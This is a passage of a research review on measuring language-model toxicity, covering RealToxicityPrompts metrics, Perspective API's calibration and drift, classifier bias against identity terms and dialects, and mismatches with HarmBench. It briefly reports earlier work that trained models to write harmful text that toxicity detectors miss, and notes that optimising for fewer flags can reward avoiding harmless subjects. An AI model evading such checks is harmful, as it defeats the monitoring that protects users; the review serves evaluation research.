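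$$1 - (1-p)^{25}$$

and this equals 0.48 when $p$ is about 2.6%. On that assumption, more than 97 in 100 of the continuations would be harmless by Perspective's standard. Real prompts differ in risk, which makes 2.6% a minimum. In the opposite extreme, 48% of the prompts would always produce toxic text and the rest never would, and the share of toxic continuations would be 48%. The published metric can't distinguish these cases, though a developer would want to handle them very differently.

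The formula also shrinks differences between models when the risk of toxicity is high. If each continuation has a 1% risk of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 0.22. It rises to 0.93 at a 10% risk and 0.996 at 20%, so halving a model's risk from 20% to 10% lowers the score by only about 0.07.

A maximum can only rise as the sample grows. When GPT-2 wrote with no prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Two figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of continuations, and the original paper includes one comparison that doesn't meet this condition. Gehman and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents cut its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, seemed to do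 better still, at 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so the team drew only 10 per prompt instead of 25. With 25, the same behaviour could have produced a figure as high as 0.37, so the experiment doesn't show which method worked better.

Continuation length also affects the score, since a longer text has more room for an offensive phrase. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested Google's model of the same name, kept the 25 continuations but let each run to 100 tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 20-token continuations.

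### The ceiling at 1

No score can exceed 1, and clearly toxic texts cluster just below it. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) ran four open chat models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 30,000 of the prompts, with one continuation each, and scored the results with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The largest model, Mistral-Nemo, produced a fictional threat of murder that scored 0.996, a football fan's rant about a losing season that scored 0.995, and a report of passengers shouting at a driver that scored 0.998. Once a prompt's worst continuation scores this high, a more vicious one can barely raise the prompt's contribution to expected maximum toxicity.

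Zhou tested whether the shape of the upper tail, meaning how quickly scores thin out towards the extreme, reveals something about a model that its average does not. The tails of the raw scores looked heavy, as if extreme outputs were unusually common, but this was an effect of the scores' upper limit. After he applied the transformation $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit, the tails were light. Small samples also produced a false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the index of tail heaviness by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the rise was 0.009. The pilot's estimates were based on the 100 highest-scoring continuations in each condition, so a few unusual texts could move them. Once he had checked for such errors, tail shape did not separate any two of the four models.

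His figures also show that the average now has little toxicity to measure. In the pilot, Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model from 2024, had a mean score of about 0.003, and even the highest-scoring tenth of its continuations averaged 0.02.

### What Perspective's number means

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of a discussion. The service has separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit text, but RealToxicityPrompts uses only the general toxicity score. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the people who labelled its training data could call a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely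 to make someone leave, while the public definition requires both.

Perspective API's home page describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. Gehman and colleagues similarly treat it as a meaningful probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier, adjusting its output so that, for example, 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix that no real collection of text resembles.

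The objection matters a good deal in practice. Suppose that the scores are perfectly calibrated on the even mix, and that toxic and harmless texts look the same elsewhere but occur in different proportions. In a collection where a share $\pi$ of the texts is toxic, the odds that a text with score $s$ is toxic are

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 10% of the collection is toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has a 21% chance of being toxic, and if 2% is toxic, the chance is less than 5%. A text that scores exactly 0.5, the threshold in RealToxicityPrompts, would be no more likely to be toxic than a text picked at random from the collection.

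Human labels from another setting support the objection. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in Britain's 2017 election, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labelled toxic by the majority. The strictest annotator labelled 103 tweets toxic and the most lenient 12, but each annotator's labels gave lower probabilities than the raw scores implied. Perspective was much better at ranking tweets. Given one tweet that the majority had labelled toxic and one that it hadn't, Perspective gave the toxic one the higher score about 90% of the time. The scores can therefore be used to compare how toxic two models' text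 is under identical conditions, but not to estimate what share of readers would take offence.

Gehman and colleagues ran a small check in which three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations. Their judgements matched Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 text. With samples this small, the eight-point difference could be chance. The correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65, which is less likely to be chance. Fragments of machine text differ from the material Perspective was trained on, which was comments people had written on Wikipedia and news sites.

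Judging each prompt by the worst of its 25 continuations magnifies the classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations at random, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 0.22.

### InstructGPT under three instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used 5,000 of the same prompts, spread roughly evenly over the range of prompt toxicity. The team had each model write its single most likely continuation instead of 25 random ones and reported the mean Perspective score, so their figures aren't comparable with the maxima above. They ran each prompt three times: with no instruction, with a request to complete the sentence politely and respectfully, and with a request for "maximally biased and offensive language".

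| Model, 175 billion parameters | No instruction | Respectful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on written examples | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Preference tuning made no real difference to toxicity when the model had no instruction, but it made the model respond more strongly to instructions. The gap in toxicity score between the respectful and offensive conditions was 0.05 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT. At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored 0.512 with the offensive instruction, while GPT-3 scored 0.261. This is as expected from the training, in which OpenAI prioritized helping the user and let the model comply with harmful requests. The usual test, which gives no instruction, would not have shown that the model had become much more likely to write abuse on request.

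OpenAI's contractors also rated continuations of 1,729 prompts. In line with Perspective's scores, they rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were instructed to be respectful, and about as toxic without that instruction. They rated the model fine-tuned on written examples the least toxic, but its continuations fit the prompts worst and the contractors liked them least. The OpenAI team suspected that this model was producing very short or broken text.

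### Sentence completion as a test of a chat model

Gehman and colleagues designed the test to resemble autocomplete, which makes it a fair test of a model that only predicts text. In this setting, the prompt largely determines how toxic the model's continuation is. Du and colleagues found that the toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, whereas human continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic.

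A chat model given half a sentence from a web page may finish it, but it may also ask what the user wants, comment on the fragment or decline to continue. Those other replies are likely to score close to 0, regardless of what the model would write if asked for abuse. Perspective does not accept empty text, so Du and colleagues gave empty continuations a toxicity of 0, comparing them to a chatbot that refuses to respond.

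A fall in toxicity after preference tuning can therefore mean that the model has stopped adding unrequested insults, or only that it has stopped completing sentences. A team can tell these apart by counting the outputs that continue the prompt and comparing the scores of those outputs alone. The offensive instruction in OpenAI's test is closer to how people misuse a chat model because it makes a request, but it covers only requests for offensive language.

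## When do toxicity classifiers mislabel text, and what harms can they not see?

A toxicity classifier can flag harmless text or pass hateful text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind showed that false alarms matter more as a model becomes less toxic. They started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text and tried three ways to detoxify it. First, they retrained it on web pages after removing those above a certain Perspective score. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Second, they filtered the model's output by sampling up to four continuations and returning the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Third, they used PPLM, which Gehman and colleagues had already tried on GPT-2. Together, the three methods cut the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts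 from 0.87 to 0.08 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 for non-toxic ones, though the researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and to measure the results.

For each version of the model, the team then had at least three raters read each of 300 continuations and judge whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. Their average ratings fell along with Perspective's, so detoxification did work. But among the continuations that still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. This gap widened as the team applied stronger methods, until most of the high-scoring texts were false positives. The high-scoring texts included a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for lessons on the double bass and bassoon (0.95). With all three methods combined, only three continuations in the sample scored this high, so the trend across versions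 is better evidence than the result for that version alone.

Many of the flagged texts mentioned gay people. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such texts, judged 32% harmless and 34% toxic, and could not decide about the rest, so human labels are not exact either. The raters' instructions left unclear whether text is toxic if it quotes an insult, reports a crime neutrally or is rude about Nazis.

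### Why false alarms take over

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). If a share $\pi$ of the texts is toxic, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 texts.

| Toxic texts | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
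|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 250 (2.5%) | 200 | 195 | 51% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 40 | 199 | 17% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in all three rows. Between the first row and the last, the model's toxic output falls to a twentieth, but the number of flags only falls from 980 to 239. After that, the flag count is a poor measure of toxicity. Removing every remaining toxic text would eliminate 40 flags, while halving the number of harmless texts that set off the classifier would eliminate about 100. A team that keeps choosing the version with the fewest flags will therefore tend to choose one that avoids certain harmless subjects.

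Tests on balanced data hide this problem. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues report a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. On a set of news comments, half of them toxic, Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic comments and flagged 3.3% of the non-toxic ones, so 96% of its flags were right. If the same error rates held for a model whose output was 0.5% toxic, only 11% of the flags would be right. The real figure could be even lower, because the audit kept only comments on which all the annotators agreed, and these are easier to classify.

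### Words that name groups

Classifiers learn to treat the names of minority groups as signs of abuse because those names appear so often in abusive training text. In HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset that the audit also used, annotators labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing one of the audit's neutral words for a minority. A classifier trained on such data could do well by flagging the word and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

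To measure this, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues took ready-made sentences and replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority, changing nothing else. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the toxicity score in every service. "Gay" alone raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to push many harmless sentences above a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latinx people usually lowered the score a little. The team also read a sample of each service's mistakes. Neutral statements that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Slurs in harmless contexts made up 23% of Perspective's false positives.

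Toxicity classifiers can mislabel slurs and insults used in friendly ways. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a review with two authors from an online-safety company, describes results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences in which the same word appears in hateful and harmless uses. Four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing. The review attributes this difference to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs. It also cites a 2021 study of Twitter accounts in which a significant number of prominent drag queens scored as more toxic than white nationalists, partly because drag queens use mock insults to show solidarity with each other.

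When a developer uses such a classifier to make a model less toxic, the model can become worse at writing about the people concerned. Welbl and colleagues measured how well their models predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. After filtering, it did worse on both, with a larger decline for women. Among ethnic groups, the decline was smallest for text about European Americans and largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. A toxicity score would not reveal these losses and would show only an improvement.

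### Dialect and language

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five tended to label tweets in African-American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. The bias starts with the labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) points to a strong correlation between annotators' judgements of toxicity and signs of the dialect, and training tends to amplify this correlation. In an experiment that Sabadin and colleagues describe, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

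Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to ignore signs of African-American English, which substantially reduced false positives with little loss of accuracy. The problem persists in classifiers that people still use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open model, on average scored text in the dialect 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in standard English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

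Two sets of texts can differ in content as well as dialect, so a higher average toxicity score for one doesn't prove that the classifier is wrong. Welbl and colleagues therefore also had people rate models' continuations of tweets in African-American English and in "White-aligned" English, with 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

| Model | Toxicity probability, African-American | Toxicity probability, White-aligned | Human toxicity rating, African-American | Human toxicity rating, White-aligned |
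|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Most strictly filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The automatic scores differed by dialect, while the human ratings were about the same. This probably reflects bias in the classifier, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If every prompt carried the same risk, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to risks of only about 5.0% and 3.5% per continuation. The human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could not have detected a real difference of that size.

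*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average for texts in African-American Language than for texts in mainstream White English. A team that checks its toxicity scores against its reward scores may therefore find that the two agree when both are wrong.

The language of a text can affect its toxicity score more than its dialect does. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, used Perspective to score 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, both in the original and in machine translation into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation could have lowered the scores by softening swear words, but Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of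 the same articles, though encyclopedia text is rarely rude.

With the threshold of 0.7 that Perspective recommended, a moderator would have removed ten times more of the German tweets than of the English ones. More than a tenth of the German scores also fell on a few exact values. No other language in the study had such spikes, so the high German scores are more likely due to a technical fault in the model than to ruder tweets. Nogara and colleagues scored the texts in 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the model since. Comparisons from those years that used Perspective to score a chatbot's German and English output are still unreliable unless somebody has corrected the German scores.

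Newer classifiers cover many more languages, but not equally well. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models (language models trained to screen text for harm), on hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the languages handled best and worst grew.

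### Language models as labellers

With Perspective about to close, many teams will use a general language model to label toxicity instead, but such a model can have its own biases. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave 1.25 million news comments to Claude Haiku 5.5 and compared its labels with those of crowd raters. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding rates for a single human rater were 6% and 10%.

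Yue and Vance tested whether Haiku is more likely to label text toxic when it addresses someone as "you". They changed only the pronouns, because people who write "you" may also be ruder. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". It flagged 28.4% of clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, and 19.5% after the switch to the third person. The problem persisted when they told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic.

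Haiku's results also show how a low base rate reduces the share of flags that are correct. In a sample where raters called 7.5% of comments toxic, Haiku flagged 65.0% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the rest, so only about 22% of its flags agreed with the raters. With the same error rates, about 78% would have agreed if half the comments had been toxic.

These results come from arguments in the comments under news articles and may not apply to conversations with chatbots. In a set of conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party, the word "you" did not raise Haiku's false positive rate.

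Other recent studies have had much better results with language models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged texts at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was given a detailed definition of toxicity with rules for borderline cases, and its labels for 766 posts had a kappa of 0.72 with human labels. Haiku's kappa on the news comments was 0.24.

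*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports a check of 200 software discussions that a language model had flagged, and found only 7 harmless. The annotator checked the model's verdicts instead of labelling the texts from scratch, which may have favoured agreement, but hardly enough to explain so few mistakes. Language models can clearly label toxicity well on some material with some instructions. A team can't know whether this holds for its own material and instructions until people have labelled some of its texts.

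### Hate without hateful words

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because people rarely review the texts that a classifier passes. They are most common when a text expresses contempt without insults or slurs. ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, consists largely of such cases. One statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. In the 2024 audit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, Microsoft's service missed 63.9% and Amazon's missed 51.9%. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to these misses. Perspective also missed 55% of the hateful texts in a second, human-written dataset, so ToxiGen's artificial origin does not explain the failure.

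Perspective missed hateful ToxiGen statements partly because of where the threshold was set. Given one hateful and one harmless statement, it gave the hateful one the higher score 83% of the time, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements, but it would also have raised the false positive rate, which is a serious problem when most text is harmless.

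Because of these misses, a toxicity score can improve while a model stays just as hateful. Suppose that 4% of a model's outputs are openly hateful and another 4% are hateful by implication. If Perspective missed hate at the rates it did on the news comments and ToxiGen, it would flag 4.1% of the outputs, ignoring false alarms. If training then turned all the open hate into the implied kind, Perspective would flag only 2.0%, although 8% of the outputs would still be hateful.

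*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that rewarded models for writing harmful text that existing detectors classed as non-toxic. It also cites evidence that GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor, and that the guard models ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard often failed to flag it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to missing context, since most detectors are given only the post and not the background that a reader would use to interpret it.

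One partial remedy is to add a classifier trained on implied hate, which makes it harder for a model to improve its score just by avoiding rude words. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which presents a method for making models less toxic, added one because Detoxify had been trained mostly on explicit text. On this second classifier, a simple word filter lowered a small model's toxicity probability only from 0.56 to 0.46, while the paper's method lowered it to 0.23.

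Chatbots pose difficulties for toxicity classifiers that social-media posts do not. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety testing, describes ToxicChat, a benchmark built from real questions to chatbots, on which detectors trained on existing datasets of harmful content did poorly. The survey also describes LifeTox, a collection of advice about everyday life that is harmful but may contain no hostility towards anyone.

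### Harmful help in polite language

Even a perfect toxicity classifier would pass clear, courteous instructions for making a poison, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity does not include this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues gave two other examples in 2021: wrong medical information and disinformation that misleads voters. Detecting these harms requires a different test, because more training data or a better threshold can't help.

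Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, compared four such tests on the same five models. The first was a sample of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, graded by Perspective. The second was HarmBench, with 200 harmful requests and a language model that judges whether the answer carries out the request. The third was DoNotAnswer, with 939 requests that a model should decline and a classifier that recognises refusals. The fourth was ToxiGen, with its own classifier for implied hate. The models' results on the first two tests were very different.

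| Model | Harmful requests carried out, HarmBench | Toxic continuations, toxic prompts | Toxic continuations, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.5% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 31.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Mistral-7B carried out nearly nine in ten harmful requests, but Perspective rated only one in 200 of its continuations of non-toxic prompts as toxic. Of the five models, Llama 2 carried out the fewest harmful requests and had the highest toxicity rate on the non-toxic prompts. A buyer who compared only those toxicity rates would have ranked the most cautious model last. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't measure current systems, but the mismatch between the tests doesn't depend on the models' age.

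Gugg and colleagues then ran all four classifiers on every response, which gave six pairs to compare on each of the four benchmarks. Cohen's kappa was below 0.20 in 22 of the 24 comparisons. It was 0.006 between Perspective and the HarmBench judge on responses to HarmBench's requests. Gugg and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that automated safety tests are unreliable, which is true to some extent.

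But the classifiers detect different things, so much of their disagreement is not error. The DoNotAnswer classifier detects refusals, and a model that continues a harmless sentence has not refused anything. Kappa is also bound to be low when one classifier flags far more than the other. Suppose Perspective flags 1% of answers and the HarmBench judge flags 36%, including every answer that Perspective flags. They agree on 65% of the answers, but chance alone would give 63.7%, so kappa is only 0.04, even if neither classifier made a mistake.

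The two comparisons above 0.20 fit this explanation. On HarmBench, the judge and the refusal classifier reached 0.38, which is expected when most answers either refuse a request or carry it out. On RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier, which both look for offensive language, reached 0.33. The 0.33 is more worrying than the figures near zero, because two tools with such similar aims should agree more often.

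Results also changed when Gugg and colleagues asked the models to summarise each input instead of responding to it. The share of Mistral-7B's outputs classified as toxic rose from 5.9% to 24.4% on toxic RealToxicityPrompts inputs, and from 1.4% to 34.3% on hateful ToxiGen statements. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests the model carried out fell from 89% to 13%. These changes don't necessarily mean the models became more or less safe, because a summary of a hateful statement repeats some of its content, whereas a summary of a request for dangerous instructions doesn't contain the instructions. But the usual test would have been a poor way for a company to predict how often its summarising tool repeats abuse.

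Specialist vocabulary may cause misses too. Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts for finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering, with instructions to keep any malicious intent. Perspective flagged fewer continuations in all four settings. For Mistral-7B on toxic prompts, the rate fell from 5.9% to 0.9% in the finance version. They conclude that technical wording hides toxicity from the classifier. That may be right, but GPT-4o may also have toned down the prompts, and the models may have responded to businesslike wording with politer text. Another language model rated the rewrites as mostly faithful, but the team did not have people label the new continuations, which would be needed to tell whether Perspective missed toxic text or the continuations were less toxic.

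## Can toxicity scores be compared across years and tools?

Perspective's errors changed from year to year, which makes its toxicity scores harder to compare than if the errors had stayed the same. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without version numbers or a full record of changes. It announced some updates in an online group but warned there that it could not cover them all. Two papers that both measure toxicity with Perspective may therefore have used different classifiers, and their readers cannot tell whether they did.

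### The same sentences, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The dataset's published scores date from before September 2020.

| Toxicity score of the whole sentence | Sentences, 2020 scores | Sentences, 2023 scores |
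|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Among the prompts alone, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

Many of the changes look like corrections. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the prompts that lost the toxic label often contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex". Scores fell most for prompts with non-American names and places or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", and rose most for prompts with slurs. Jigsaw had probably reduced Perspective's known bias against words that name groups. The evidence is a word cloud and some examples, so it doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements. Even if the classifier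 improved, its new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

### How a fresh score can look like progress

Researchers who propose a new method often copy the older methods' results from earlier papers and score only their own model's text. If Perspective has since started giving the same text lower scores, the new model will score lower than the older ones even if its text is just as toxic.

This effect was large for UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its expected maximum toxicity was reported as 0.332 in late 2022. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations with Perspective and got 0.236. A new method that produced identical text could therefore have appeared 29% less toxic than UDDIA's published result.

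The UDDIA paper took its baseline results from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored every method's text with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA compared less well with the other methods than in the published results. DAPT, which further trains a model on non-toxic text, compared better. The shifts were modest, at 0.11 and 0.15 on a scale from the least toxic method to the most toxic.

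Toxicity probability is especially sensitive to retraining of the classifier, since one flag in 25 continuations is enough. If each continuation has a 2.6% chance of being flagged, the toxicity probability is 0.48. If a new version of the classifier flags six fewer continuations per thousand, the chance drops to 2.0% and the toxicity probability falls to 0.40.

The prompts are a less obvious source of distortion. Most researchers use the 2020 scores to split prompts into toxic and non-toxic, even when they rescore the continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' toxicity scores rose, most of all on the toxic prompts.

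Regrouping the prompts can raise the averages of both groups even when no text changes. Suppose the worst continuations of two toxic prompts score 0.8 and 0.6, and those of two non-toxic prompts score 0.3 each. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3. If the new classifier moves the 0.6 prompt into the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.8 and 0.4. The old grouping includes milder prompts in the toxic set, so a model tested with that grouping looks less toxic than it would if one version of Perspective had scored everything.

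### A ranking that moved by itself

HELM, a public benchmark that tests many language models on the same tasks, includes a toxicity test with five continuations for each of 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts. The test's main measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that Perspective classifies as toxic. HELM's maintainers scored each model when they added it and did not rescore it later. In April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models.

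The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank (1st is the least toxic). The toxic fraction of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, and its rank improved from 35th to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places because other models had moved past it.

These changes in rank make the change in scores look larger than it was, because scores in the middle of the table were very close together. After rescoring, the model in 17th place had a toxic fraction of 0.083 and the one in 34th had 0.101. If the 5,000 continuations were independent draws, a toxic fraction of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.004 from chance alone. Many of these models were too close to rank even if the classifier had never changed. The top models, most of them from Cohere, stayed among the ten least toxic throughout.

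Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors publish their models' continuations with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing results rescore the older text first. Maintainers of a benchmark that keeps adding models should also rescore a fixed set of texts with each addition. If those scores have changed, they need to rescore every earlier model. Rescoring is possible only while Perspective is still running.

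### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and it stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February. Teams that had no access by then can't rescore text with Perspective, and from January 2027 nobody will be able to. An old Perspective score will then be comparable with a new result only if the researchers who reported it saved the text, so that another classifier can score both the old and new text.

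In their review of Perspective's history, Hartmann and colleagues show how much research this affects. Of the 241 papers they found, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, 83 tested it as a detector, and 18 critiqued it. They say it became popular partly because it was free and fast, covered 18 languages and returned a single number. Once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts and HELM had adopted it, other researchers needed it to make their results comparable.

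The review also reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. A 20-token continuation fits within this limit, but the score for a chatbot's 3,000-character answer covers only the first sixth, so an answer that begins politely and becomes abusive later could still get a low toxicity score.

To preserve something of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026 and published the results. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. They will need to get the texts from the original datasets, because the archive holds only scores and identifiers. Perspective never supplied version numbers, so the scores have time stamps instead, and a retraining during those three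 months would be hard to spot. The archive also can't supply scores for text that future models write.

### When one tool filters, labels and grades

Retraining makes scores drift, but Hartmann and colleagues consider another problem more serious. Developers used Perspective at several stages of building a language model, and it made the same mistakes at each stage.

Jigsaw's early tests found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Suppose a developer removes every web page that Perspective flags from a training collection. Pages with sentences like this one are lost, and a model trained on the rest learns less about gay people and writes about them less. Suppose other researchers use Perspective's scores as labels to train a toxicity classifier, which learns that the sentence is toxic. If both teams then evaluate their work with Perspective, the language model scores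 well because it avoids the subject, and the classifier scores well because it repeats Perspective's error. Politely worded hatred is also missed at every stage, because the filter leaves it in, the labels mark it as harmless, and the final test passes it.

A better classifier can score lower on a benchmark labelled by Perspective. In a small check by Gehman and colleagues, Perspective's labels for GPT-2's text matched human judgement 80% of the time. If those labels were used as a benchmark, a classifier that agreed perfectly with the human judgements would score 80%, while one that reproduced all of Perspective's mistakes would score 100%.

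The errors go unnoticed only when Perspective is the only check. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both filtering and grading, but found its false alarms by asking people to read the output. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on a literature search and qualitative evidence. Their survey also assigns each paper to a single use, so it can't show how often one project used Perspective for both filtering and grading.

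They also acknowledge that outsiders could document Perspective's faults unusually well because Jigsaw published model cards, technical papers, training data and its own tests for bias. Perspective's closed competitors offer no comparable record. This matters when choosing a replacement, because the long list of criticisms is not evidence that Perspective was worse than those competitors. In one evaluation on real-world posts, cited in the review, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic models.

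Switching to a new tool can bring the circularity back. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) rejected Perspective because an outside service could change between runs. It instead used Claude Haiku as the judge, but Haiku is also an outside service and was one of the four models being tested. The paper reports clear differences in toxicity between the three open models and Haiku, the only closed one. Some of that difference may come from the judge, since Haiku graded its own outputs.

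### What the replacements measure

The main candidates differ from Perspective, and from one another, in what they count as harmful.

| Tool | What counts as harmful | Versions | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Jigsaw's definition of toxicity | No version numbers; closes on 31 December 2026 | 18 |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's definition, learned from its public data | Weights to download, but several models share the name | 7 |
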